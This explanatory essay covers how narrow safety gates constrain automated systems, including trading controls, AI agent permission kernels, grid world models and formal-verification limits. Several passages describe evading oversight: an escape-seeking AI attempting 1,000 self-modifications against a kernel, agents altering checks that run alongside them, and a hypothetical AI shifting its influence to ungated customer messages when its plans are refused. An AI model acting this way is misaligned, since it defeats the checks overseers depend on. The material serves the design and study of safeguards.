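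Knight Capital had been subject to the rule for about a year when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The firm handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on that function.

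When trading opened, orders with that setting triggered the old code on the eighth server. The code had originally stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of short positions in other shares.

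Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the router, but the fault was inside the router. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Such a check wouldn't have needed a model of the stock market, because if a customer has asked for 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, another order for the same request must be a mistake.

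A spending limit could also have stopped the losses. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then malfunctioned too.

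Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it satisfied the Market Access Rule, but it had not considered what would happen if the router failed. The firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule made a gate compulsory but did not ensure that Knight's gate worked, or even that it was in the right place.

European rules specify the checks in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has an article on *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, which requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and size of their orders and the number of messages they send. Exchanges and other trading venues must run their own checks on price, value and size, under an article that Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reproduces in *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*. An order may therefore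 have to pass two gates, one run by the trading firm and the other by the venue.

The pre-trade check has grown. In the US, every broker with market access must run it, even when trading with its own money, and it covers shares, options and debt securities. But it still applies only to sending an order to a market. The SEC called brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets" in its order, but the rule gives them no authority over anything else their customers do.

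The rule also requires each broker to control only its own errors and exposure, not to predict the market. The SEC was worried about wider disruption, and it cited the crash of 6 May 2010, when prices fell by more than 5% in minutes before recovering. But a broker could hardly calculate whether an order would set off a crash like that, because the answer depends on how everyone else would react. The required controls are much easier to apply and probably prevent some of the same harm.

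### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read files, run programs or send messages. Developers restrict agents with permission rules, which might limit an agent to the files in one folder. A policy engine is a program that checks an agent's actions against these written rules. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes two from the spring of 2026, Galileo's Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which both run inside the agent's own software.

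Dobrin and Chmiel, whose company ARYA Labs makes a competing product, argue that this is the wrong place for a gate, because an agent may be able to alter or avoid a check that runs alongside it. Galileo deliberately put the check inside the agent's software, where it can inspect every step and not only the actions that would reach a gate at the boundary.

ARYA's gate is a separate program called a kernel. Requests must pass through four checkpoints to reach it, any of which can refuse them, and the agent won't start if it can't reach the kernel. In one test, an AI designed to escape tried to modify itself 1,000 times. The kernel refused all 704 attempts to change safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. When the operator set the AI's permitted autonomy to zero, the kernel refused 300 more changes, including 91 harmless ones. The researchers present this as evidence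 about the attacks they tried, not as proof that no attack would work.

They proved something much narrower. If recent calls to the kernel have failed, a small function refuses further requests for a set period, then allows one trial request at a time. A verification tool confirmed that the function behaves correctly for all 12 possible combinations of inputs. Another tool proved that the gate fails closed in a simplified model of the system. These proofs are useful because a gate might start letting everything through during an outage, but they don't show whether the rules themselves are sensible. The design also doesn't address the content of the AI's text, malicious instructions hidden in its input, attacks that overload the kernel, or misuse by an operator who holds the signing key.

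*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves more about the rules. It shows that the software around the AI enforces them whichever actions the AI chooses, in any order, assuming only that each action belongs to a type the software accepts. The method was applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents that has only four types of action. The proof shows that the agent can read files only inside an assigned folder, can use only approved tools, and can't exceed a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proof. Dafny, a conventional proof checker, then verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

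A more capable AI would not weaken this guarantee, because the proof does not rely on the AI's limitations, but a broader set of permitted actions would weaken it. If the agent were allowed to run any command on the computer, the proof could establish that it had used that action correctly but very little about what the command did. Moon and Varshney therefore see the design of a narrow interface as the main source of safety. They leave larger frameworks, with dozens of action types, to future work.

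The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to affect the outside world. It doesn't cover faults in the programming language, operating system or hardware, or the truth of what the agent writes. If the approved tools include email, the gate could restrict who receives a message but couldn't detect a lie in it.

One of their findings is a warning for any system that has AI write its specifications. The researchers gave the models a template for the safety rules, but in one test it had no place for the kind of action the agent was taking. When the models could also see the agent's source code, they left the relevant part of the record blank. The rule then held automatically, as a rule about every visitor holds in an empty building. The specification passed all three quality checks and the proof was valid, but nothing was monitoring the action.

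### Why these gates stayed narrow

All of these gates check a few things that are easy to measure. A trip needs a pressure reading, a pre-trade check needs prices and quantities, and an agent's permission rule may need only a file name. It is hard to dispute whether a reading is above its limit, and the gate seldom needs information from outside the organisation. A world-model gatekeeper for a grid would need the state of the whole network plus forecasts of weather and demand, and much of that information would come from outside.

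The designers of these gates also fixed the list of actions in advance. In ARYA's kernel, an agent can't add a new type of request while the system is running, because the operator would have to rebuild and reinstall the program. The detailed rules are easier to change, though, and if a type of request has no rules, every request of that type is allowed. Fixed lists would be harder to use with a gatekeeper AI, since part of its appeal is that it could approve plans nobody had thought of. A day's dispatch schedule, for example, combines so many settings that nobody could list all the acceptable combinations.

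Each gate has a local owner who bears much of the harm when it goes wrong. If a plant shuts down for no reason, its operator loses production, and if the protection fails, the operator may lose the plant. Brokers are legally responsible for all trading under their identity. Owners therefore have reason to avoid gates that block too much or too little. They don't bear all the harm, though, since Knight's errors also changed the prices other investors paid. A gatekeeper for a single grid company could also have a local owner, but one that applied a nation's definition of harm could not, because no single company would bear the consequences of getting the definition wrong.

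Finally, none of these gates has to predict distant effects while running. Engineers have already decided that closing the valve is safe, and a blocked order normally leaves the market as it was. A world-model gatekeeper, by contrast, is designed to predict what a proposed action would lead to, perhaps 24 hours later, and refusing an action isn't necessarily harmless when customers need electricity.

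These cases can't show which condition matters most, because every gate met all of them to some degree. But they do show that a gate can be made compulsory without widening what it controls. Rafy's small grid checker also suggests that a gate can use a world model and stay narrow, since the checker accepts only four kinds of command and checks only their immediate effects. An operator who wanted a gate for a full day's schedule could still keep it locally owned and limited to dispatch, but would have to predict what customers, generators and neighbouring networks would do that day.

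## Where the world model stops in connected infrastructure

A model of a power grid has to stop somewhere, and things outside it can still disrupt the grid. Many power stations burn gas that comes through other companies' pipelines, and some of the equipment that keeps the gas flowing runs on electricity. If engineers leave the pipelines out of the model, they have to make an assumption about them, and the certificate is no more reliable than that assumption.

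In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asks for models from different fields that fit together. The examples include a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid and vaccine research that changes the course of an epidemic. A model for balancing electricity could therefore have to extend, in two steps, to a vaccine laboratory. Dalrymple wanted models of "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm", though only for the aspects of the world that matter to the task. During the programme, specifications would also concentrate on harm that starts within the system. The gate would then cover a line that its own schedule overloads, but perhaps not a blackout that starts at a gas well, even though customers lose power in both cases.

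### Four kinds of dependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) distinguishes four ways one infrastructure can depend on another. A Penn State World Campus course on health care systems reprints the definitions.

- **Physical:** one system needs something the other produces. A railway and a coal-fired power station can depend on each other in this way.
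- **Cyber:** a system needs information that arrives over a network, such as the signals that control a power grid or the movement of railcars.
- **Geographic:** two systems share a location. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, although neither has any effect on the other.
- **Logical:** the connection is of some other kind, often a human decision. When petrol is cheap, for example, more people drive on holiday and the roads fill up.

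Each kind of dependence enlarges a world model differently. Engineers can often reduce a physical dependence to a few numbers, such as the pressure at which gas reaches a power station. In a geographic dependence, nothing passes between the two systems, so the model has to include the flood or fire that could damage both. For a cyber dependence, the model has to allow for late or false data.

Logical dependence is the hardest to include. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, attribute it to human decisions and write that analysts rarely include it when assessing how one system relies on another. In one of their examples, political events make one company's operations riskier, which raises prices for another company. A gate's world model could include every pipe and cable and still omit this effect.

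### What an assumption about gas does to the certificate

The certificate for the grid's daily schedule put the chance of an overload at no more than 0.00244, against a limit of 0.005. Suppose that the model behind it treats gas as always available, but supply could fail on up to one day in 100. When gas-fired stations stop, power has to come from further away, which can overload lines that had plenty of room before. If the model doesn't cover that situation, the gate has to assume the worst, which is that every gas failure causes an overload:

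P(overload) ≤ P(overload while gas is steady) + P(gas fails) ≤ 0.00244 + 0.01 = 0.01244

This is about two and a half times the limit, so the gate must refuse the schedule. The operator then has three options.

The operator can add the gas network to the model, so the verifier can calculate what a failure would do. If at most one gas failure in five would overload a line, the bound falls to 0.00244 + 0.002 = 0.00444, and the schedule passes.

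The operator can also accept a certificate from the gas company proving that supply will fail on no more than one day in 500. The bound is then again 0.00444, and the grid model needs only that one number. But the operator has to trust someone else's proof, and Ammann notes that the recipient needs good reason to believe that such a proof concerns the actual system. The gas company may also want to keep details of its network private. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, but expects that adapting them will take more research.

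Finally, the operator can hold more reserve in power stations that start quickly and don't burn gas. The verifier then looks for a certificate that holds whether or not the gas arrives. The model has to include the possibility that the gas stops, but not the causes. The operator pays for this reserve every day, even when the gas flows normally.

Only the first option makes the model much larger. As a rough rule, the same arithmetic lets a model stop where the probabilities of its outside assumptions failing add up to no more than the remaining 0.00256. If the grid relied equally on gas, cooling water, a telephone network and a neighbouring grid, each could fail on at most 0.064% of days, or about once every four years. The more neighbours a system has, the more reliable each one needs to be, unless the operator models them or pays for protection against their failures.

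### Three blackouts that crossed a boundary

On a hot afternoon in September 2011, a major transmission line in Arizona switched itself off. Operators must run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line, and the same line had gone out two months earlier without causing a blackout. This time, failures cascaded for 11 minutes and cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico, including all of the San Diego area.

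The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversee the reliability of the US grid, investigated. FERC and NERC (2012) found that the lost line's power had moved to smaller lines further north and overloaded three transformers at the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility. The district's study for that day used a model of peak summer conditions for everything outside its own network. In the model, power stations in Mexico with a capacity of more than 600 megawatts were running, but they had closed for maintenance. The study therefore did not show that losing the Arizona line would overload the transformers enough to shut them down.

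Other organisations had the missing information. California's grid operator had posted the closures on its public website, and the regional coordinator knew about them too. But utilities that reported their own closures to the coordinator's system couldn't see anyone else's. The neighbouring operators had a similar gap, since none of them considered the district's lower-voltage network in their next-day studies.

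FERC and NERC told operators to extend their models beyond their own borders and to update them with their neighbours' closures and planned power transfers. That required companies to share data that some considered confidential. The regional coordinator circulated a standard non-disclosure agreement, but fewer than 30 of about 100 organisations had signed it when the investigators finished their report.

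In February 2021, a long spell of extreme cold caused 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states to break down, reduce their output or fail to start. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, had known about the cold front for days, but a weather forecast couldn't show which power stations would freeze or how much gas would reach the others. Gas supply problems accounted for 27.3% of the generating failures. Wells froze or lost power, or operators closed them early to avoid damage, and gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half of its January average. Many gas-fired stations also had gas contracts that didn't guarantee delivery. A model of the Texas grid would therefore have needed to cover gas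 wells, processing plants and the terms of supply contracts.

The electricity industry's own information was also unreliable. Freezing caused 44.2% of the failures, and in 81% of those cases the unit failed at a temperature above the minimum its owner said it could withstand. A gate that relied on the owners' figures would have been wrong about many power stations at once.

To save the rest of the grid, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers, at one point removing 20,000 megawatts of demand. Some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied power stations, so the cuts reduced the gas supply further.

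The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal happened because voltage left the narrow range that grid operators have to maintain. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down.

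On 28 April 2025, the voltage in Spain rose high enough for generators to start disconnecting. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and more generators disconnected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) puts the first of three large losses of generation at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. Power returned fully after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

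ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, found that the Iberian blackout had many interacting causes, several involving equipment that the grid operator did not own. Many generators' protection settings differed from the official requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid, so a model based on those requirements would have been wrong about when generators would disconnect. Small generators, including solar panels on houses, also disconnected. The investigators could only estimate how much power this removed, and they had reports from just one maker of the inverters that connect such panels to the grid. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

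The certificate in the worked example would have helped little in Spain because it limits only overloads. Lines in parts of the Spanish grid were carrying less power than before, which helped raise the voltage, so a backup controller designed to keep lines lightly loaded might have made things worse. The automatic defence system cut off customers, but this couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Even if the model had included every solar panel in Spain, the specification would still have had to cover voltage.

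### Proving each part separately

A single model that covered everything outside these boundaries would be enormous. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985, is an alternative. Each part of a system has a contract consisting of an assumption about what it will receive and a guarantee about what it will deliver. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a part meets its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does.

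For example, the gas company might guarantee a certain pressure at the power stations, assuming its compressors (the pumps that push gas through the pipelines) receive 30 megawatts of electricity. The grid operator might guarantee those 30 megawatts, assuming the gas arrives at that pressure. Each company proves its own guarantee without needing a map of the other's network.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) explains how such contracts combine. The whole system guarantees everything its parts guarantee, and it relies on the outside world only for what the parts don't provide to each other. If a company replaces its contract with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less, the proof for the whole system still holds. The gas company could therefore rebuild a compressor station without approval from the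 grid's gatekeeper, as long as it still met its contract.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, developed a general mathematical version of this method with funding from ARIA. In its simplest form, a part has to satisfy two conditions:

- If the part is in a safe state and its input is as assumed, its next state is also safe.
- Whenever the part is in a safe state, its output is as guaranteed.

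Someone then has to check the connections. The parts' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption and whatever the whole system must guarantee. Capucci and Myers prove that if the parts and the connections pass these checks, the combined system meets its own contract, so nobody has to examine every combination of states in the gas and electricity networks.

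Capucci and Myers also cover systems that change continuously and should settle back to normal after a disturbance, as a grid should after losing a power station. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, a score that falls as the system settles. When two systems are connected, each passes disturbances on to the other, so each proof needs a margin to absorb them, which they call slack. The slack needed adds up as more systems join, so a group of closely connected systems could fail the check even if each is stable alone.

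The method is still theoretical. Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work, and their results cover only whether a system stays in a safe state. They hope to extend the method to a broader family of probabilistic certificates that are closely related to the danger score in the grid example. A grid operator can't yet use it to combine a gas company's certificate with the bound of 0.00244.

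### When the promises don't add up

In Capucci and Myers's method, the gas and electricity contracts can each rely on the other without circular reasoning, because each network's output depends only on its current state. If both networks are safe now, both deliver what their contracts require, so both will still be safe at the next step.

But the argument holds only if both networks are working at the start. If the gas and the electricity have both failed, neither company has broken its contract, because neither received the supply it had assumed. The contracts don't show how to restart either network. In Texas, some gas facilities lost electricity while power stations were short of gas, and a pair of contracts like these would have guaranteed nothing from then on. The gas company could remove the circular dependence by installing its own generators at the compressor stations, so that its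 contract no longer relied on electricity from the grid.

**Common causes** are another problem. Suppose an operator has two sources of reserve power that each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if the same cold weather causes both failures, they could coincide on as many as one day in 100. When Capucci and Myers combine systems that change randomly, they treat the random changes as independent. The sum of 0.00244 and 0.01 in the grid example doesn't have this weakness, because adding probabilities gives a valid upper limit even if the two events are related.

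Engineers can sometimes handle a common cause by making it an input to both systems, so that each company states what it could deliver at each temperature. FERC and NERC recommended something similar after the Texas blackout, asking plant owners to tell grid operators what share of their capacity would be reliable in the forecast cold. This adds the weather to the grid model but leaves out the gas wells.

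**A company may also choose to break a promise.** A proof can show that a pipeline can deliver gas at a certain pressure, but not that its owner will keep delivering when another buyer offers ten times the price. Contract penalties might help if they were larger than the profit from breaking the contract. If the grid's gatekeeper has to allow for the worst a data centre might do, the data centre's owner also has a reason to exaggerate the worst case and then charge for promising to avoid it. Mathematical contracts work best for the physical behaviour of equipment, but the system also depends on commercial agreements, such as the Texas gas contracts that didn't guarantee delivery.

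### A wider model or a wider veto

Suppose the gas company plans to shut down a compressor for maintenance. If the grid's gatekeeper has a model of the gas network, it can calculate that a power station will run short of fuel and refuse any schedule that depends on that station. The grid operator then has to find another schedule, while the gas company carries on with its maintenance. The model lets the gatekeeper predict the effects of the gas shutdown, but the gatekeeper still has authority only over the grid's schedules.

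A wider veto would let the gate block the shutdown itself. The model and the calculation might be the same, but the gas company would now bear the consequences of a veto.

In the Southwest, a wider model might have been enough. FERC and NERC concluded that if the Imperial Irrigation District had known about the closures in Mexico, it could have run more generation or taken other precautions before the line failed. It didn't need control over the Mexican stations to do that. In Texas, better information would have prevented the mistake of cutting power to gas facilities. The people who did it already had the authority to choose which customers to cut off, and needed only to know which ones kept the gas flowing. But knowing in advance that the wells would freeze would not have been enough to prevent it.

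In Spain, other companies' equipment had to behave differently. ENTSO-E (2026) called for closer coordination and more data exchange, and the expert panel also made recommendations on generators' voltage control and protection settings. A standing requirement of this kind limits what a generator's owner may do without making the owner ask permission for each action, so it gives a grid operator some of the benefits of a wider veto with much less interference. Whether grid reliability law tends to stop at such requirements is a separate question.

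Pressure to widen the gate's veto is likely to be greatest when no schedule passes. If the compressor shutdown would leave the grid so short of power that every schedule exceeded the limit, the gate could only refuse them all and hand control to a backup that might face the same shortage. Blocking the shutdown might then seem the easiest solution, but postponing maintenance could make the pipeline more dangerous, and a specification written for the grid wouldn't account for that. The grid operator could instead pay the gas company to delay the work, which would leave the decision with the people who know the compressor's condition.

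## What cannot be modelled formally, and whether that limits the gate

A gatekeeper can approve an action only after checking it against a model. Whether poor models limit its authority depends on what happens to the actions it can't model. If those actions go ahead unchecked, the gate controls only areas that have good models. It couldn't govern a whole economy, for example, because nobody has a formal model of one. But if the gate blocks every action it can't model, it will block more actions when its models are poor.

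### Which domains fit

ARIA's 2024 thesis sets two modelling criteria for early applications. A domain should be "known in principle", so its main difficulty can't be that scientists disagree about how it works or can't measure it in enough detail. Dalrymple preferred problems in which "there's just a lot of moving parts". The domain should also be "predictable in principle", so that small differences in the starting conditions don't make the forecast unreliable.

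A power grid does well on both. Engineers understand transmission lines and can measure the flows, and publishing a forecast about a line doesn't change its resistance. Individual customers are less predictable, but their differences tend to average out. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and they act independently, their total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt.

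The averaging fails when everyone reacts to the same information. If the operator forecasts cheap electricity at 2 a.m., thousands of people may set their cars to charge then, raising demand and invalidating a forecast that would otherwise have been accurate. A grid operator can tolerate this because it can measure the reaction every night as a single number.

A model of a labour market would have to capture mostly such reactions. An AI might predict a shortage of electricians and propose retraining 10,000 people. Once the plan is public, colleges, students and employers will adjust to it, perhaps turning the shortage into a surplus. Persuasion is similarly hard to model, because people who suspect a message is manipulative may do the opposite of what it urges. In politics, parties change their campaigns in response to forecasts, and a single minister's decision doesn't average out over a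 million others. Modellers can try to include these reactions, but people can then react to the improved model. A gate could instead account for every plausible reaction, though the range might be too wide to allow a useful proof.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, sets roughly the same limit. Ammann considers the approach less suitable where outcomes depend on individual people in ways that don't average out, and unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann lists electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development as good fits. Including research seems generous, since a project can depend on one person's idea.

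Dalrymple's thesis warns that models of crime and social outcomes can contain hard-to-notice biases in both their structure and their parameters, even if anyone can inspect them. A gate that relied on a biased model would enforce its biases even when the proof was valid.

### The optimistic premise

Dalrymple's earlier plan, the open agency architecture, needed much more than a model of a grid. It relied on what Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, call the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, the claim that people can build a simulation of the world precise enough that an AI verified to behave well in it will also behave well in reality. The simulation must also run efficiently enough to train an AI on it.

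Under the hypothesis, the simulation would contain a set of competing models, much like a credal set, so it wouldn't need a single correct theory. The set would have to be large enough for reality to lie close to one of the models. The simulation would also work at several scales. For a robot carrying out a chemistry experiment in a room, the model needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion but can otherwise usually ignore the molecules.

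Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Kolly and Segerie were less sure, because they didn't know how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the simulation would have to include. They also said that much human knowledge is not in a form that computers can calculate with, and that experts would struggle to check models written in unfamiliar mathematics. One researcher estimated that only three people in the world fully understood the theory of uncertainty that the plan used.

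### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), the best-known case against this approach, argues that formal methods won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term.

**Proofs are about symbols.** Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, according to one analysis Dickson cites.

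Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen, and usually for some things that couldn't. Simplified models can also work well in practice. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But nobody had proved a limit on the error from that simplification, so Ammann would add a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

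This answer is good for equipment with known physical limits but weaker for people, because a model that allows for everything people might do could leave the gate unable to approve anything. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations were feasible.

**Serious threats are too complex to model.** Dickson considers a gate that checks whether a DNA sequence could produce a harmful virus, and argues that predicting this precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

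Ammann replies that a gate could check a much narrower condition, which is whether a virus can enter human cells. A virus has to enter a cell to infect anyone, so the gate could test each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells. Each test would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they need to enter cells too.

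The test narrows the problem considerably but doesn't cover everything Dickson had in mind, because someone could also cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools. Even the narrower test may be a long way off. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that such proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of our genetic material does.

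Misinformation is even harder to model formally. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or what they will do with it, and that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Ammann doesn't contest this, since the proposal already excluded chatbots.

**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** By 2024, Google scientists had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that the data for modelling whole people won't exist any time soon. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction needs complete data. Knowing the range in which a variable starts is often enough to prove that it stays below a limit. That works for a power line, but nobody knows which brain measurements would put a useful limit on what a person might be persuaded to do.

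**The real machine may not match the one in the proof.** Even with a perfect model of a safe DNA synthesiser, a buyer would need to know that the machine in the laboratory matched it. Dickson expects this to require continual physical inspections. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, but concedes that people would still have to trust the hardware.

Ammann and Dickson still disagree about how much AI can help with the modelling, but this matters most for where the limit will be in future. They agree more about where it is now than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann defends separate gates for well-understood applications, while Dickson mainly attacks guarantees about threats that involve human bodies and minds. But Ammann also argues that many narrow gates, built with the same workflow, could together cover a wide area.

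### When a model only has to be consistent

Some important sciences fail ARIA's first criterion. Economists disagree about how economies work, for example, and epidemiologists often have to guess how people will behave. Ammann's 2026 thesis therefore suggests that verification in climate science, epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

Suppose an epidemic model assumes that 10% of workers will stay at home next month, while an economic model assumes that 2% will. A consistency check would find the conflict but would not show which figure was right. If both models assumed 2%, they would pass the check even if the true figure turned out to be 10%.

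A gate can't guarantee safety by checking consistency alone, because a plan can follow logically from false assumptions. The thesis therefore aims for models that help people make decisions in these fields, not certified AI control. If that distinction lasts, it will keep gates out of economic policy. But it may not last, because officials could come to treat a "consistent" label as approval and refuse to consider any plan without one.

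### Two impossibility proofs

Some limits would remain even with better science. Two papers from 2026 prove that no gate can correctly sort every program into safe or unsafe, even when everyone agrees exactly what counts as unsafe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gate that reads a program before it runs, where the forbidden action is opening a safe.

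For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then opens the safe if M finishes. The new program is harmless only if M runs forever. A gate that judged every program correctly would therefore also determine whether any given M finishes.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. The program would run forever if the prediction was that it would finish, and finish if the prediction was that it would run forever. The method would be wrong either way, so neither it nor the perfect gate can exist.

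The gate's difficulty lies in confirming that a program will never open the safe. Anyone watching can confirm that a program has opened it, but a program that has left it closed for a million steps might open it on the next one. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared.

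In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents. Their agent runs a harmless tool and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous means predicting whether the tool will finish. They conclude that no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones.

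A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of them can run code, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data. The researchers compare this to a chatbot that talks a person into committing a crime. The comparison is loose, since people can refuse in a way a code interpreter can't, but it shows why a gate that checks only an agent's tools would miss persuasion.

The theorems rule out less than the papers' titles suggest. No gate can approve every safe program and refuse every unsafe one if the programs may be written in a general-purpose language, may run for any length of time, and are judged by what they do. A gate can still refuse every unsafe program if it also refuses some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that such a gate can work well if everything it must approve is on a machine-checkable list that contains nothing forbidden. Linux already has a similar gate,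 a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

The gate will always leave some safe programs off the list. For any reliable set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own approval under those rules and opens the safe if it finds that approval. Reliable rules can't approve this program, because it would then open the safe. The program therefore never opens the safe, so it is safe even though the gate can never approve it.

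The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had made a related point about an earlier version of the halting argument in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behaviour is easy to predict. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", also argues in a reply to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify every possible program if they write the ones they need in a form they can verify.

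A time limit makes the question answerable in principle, but perhaps not in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must sometimes take about as long as running the program for the full time allowed. Franco and Gershenson calculate that if a checker can only observe the agent's behaviour, it may have to examine more than 10⁵⁰ situations for an agent that remembers its last 50 results, each a single digit. Reading the agent's code can help, but they prove that the problem remains extremely hard in the worst case.

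Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the first eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on the programs' length, but watching 128 steps caught them all. The difficult programs are those designed to defeat the check. A capable AI might write one, but a gate that refuses whatever it can't verify would refuse it.

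Both papers also assume that someone has already identified the forbidden action. They don't address whether a world model correctly predicts that a schedule will overload a line. The halting argument would apply to a gate that must approve any software an AI might write, which is closer to what governing a whole economy would involve. It doesn't apply directly to a dispatch schedule, because a schedule isn't an arbitrary program.

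Such a gate would also have to consider how agents interact. Franco and Gershenson describe one agent that only sends a number and another that runs a dangerous program if it receives that number. The two are dangerous only in combination. The contracts used for connected infrastructure could handle this pair by stating which messages the second agent must never receive. Someone would then have to enforce that condition on everyone who could contact it.

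### One message, two kinds of gate

Suppose the grid's best schedule for a cold evening has a certified overload risk of up to 0.8%, above the limit of 0.5%. The AI proposes texting two million households to ask them to delay charging their cars. If demand falls by at least 3%, the bound drops to 0.4% and the schedule passes. But nobody can prove how people will respond. Some will ignore the message, and others may fear a blackout and charge everything at once, which would raise demand.

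**If the gate covers only dispatch commands**, the AI can send the message without approval. Because the households may not help, the gate refuses the schedule until the meters show that demand has fallen. Poor knowledge of human behaviour has limited the gate's authority to the equipment, as expected from the argument from modelling.

Messages that bypass the gate let the AI affect the grid in a way that nobody checks. If the gate often refuses its dispatch plans, the AI may rely more on messages, because those always go through. A narrow gate can therefore shift an AI's influence towards the areas that people understand least.

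**If every action by the AI needs approval and the gate fails closed**, the gate blocks the message because it can't rule out that the message would raise demand. It would have to block most other messages to customers for similar reasons, along with advertisements and price negotiations. The gap in the model therefore has the same effect as a ban on talking to customers, even though no regulator has decided to impose one.

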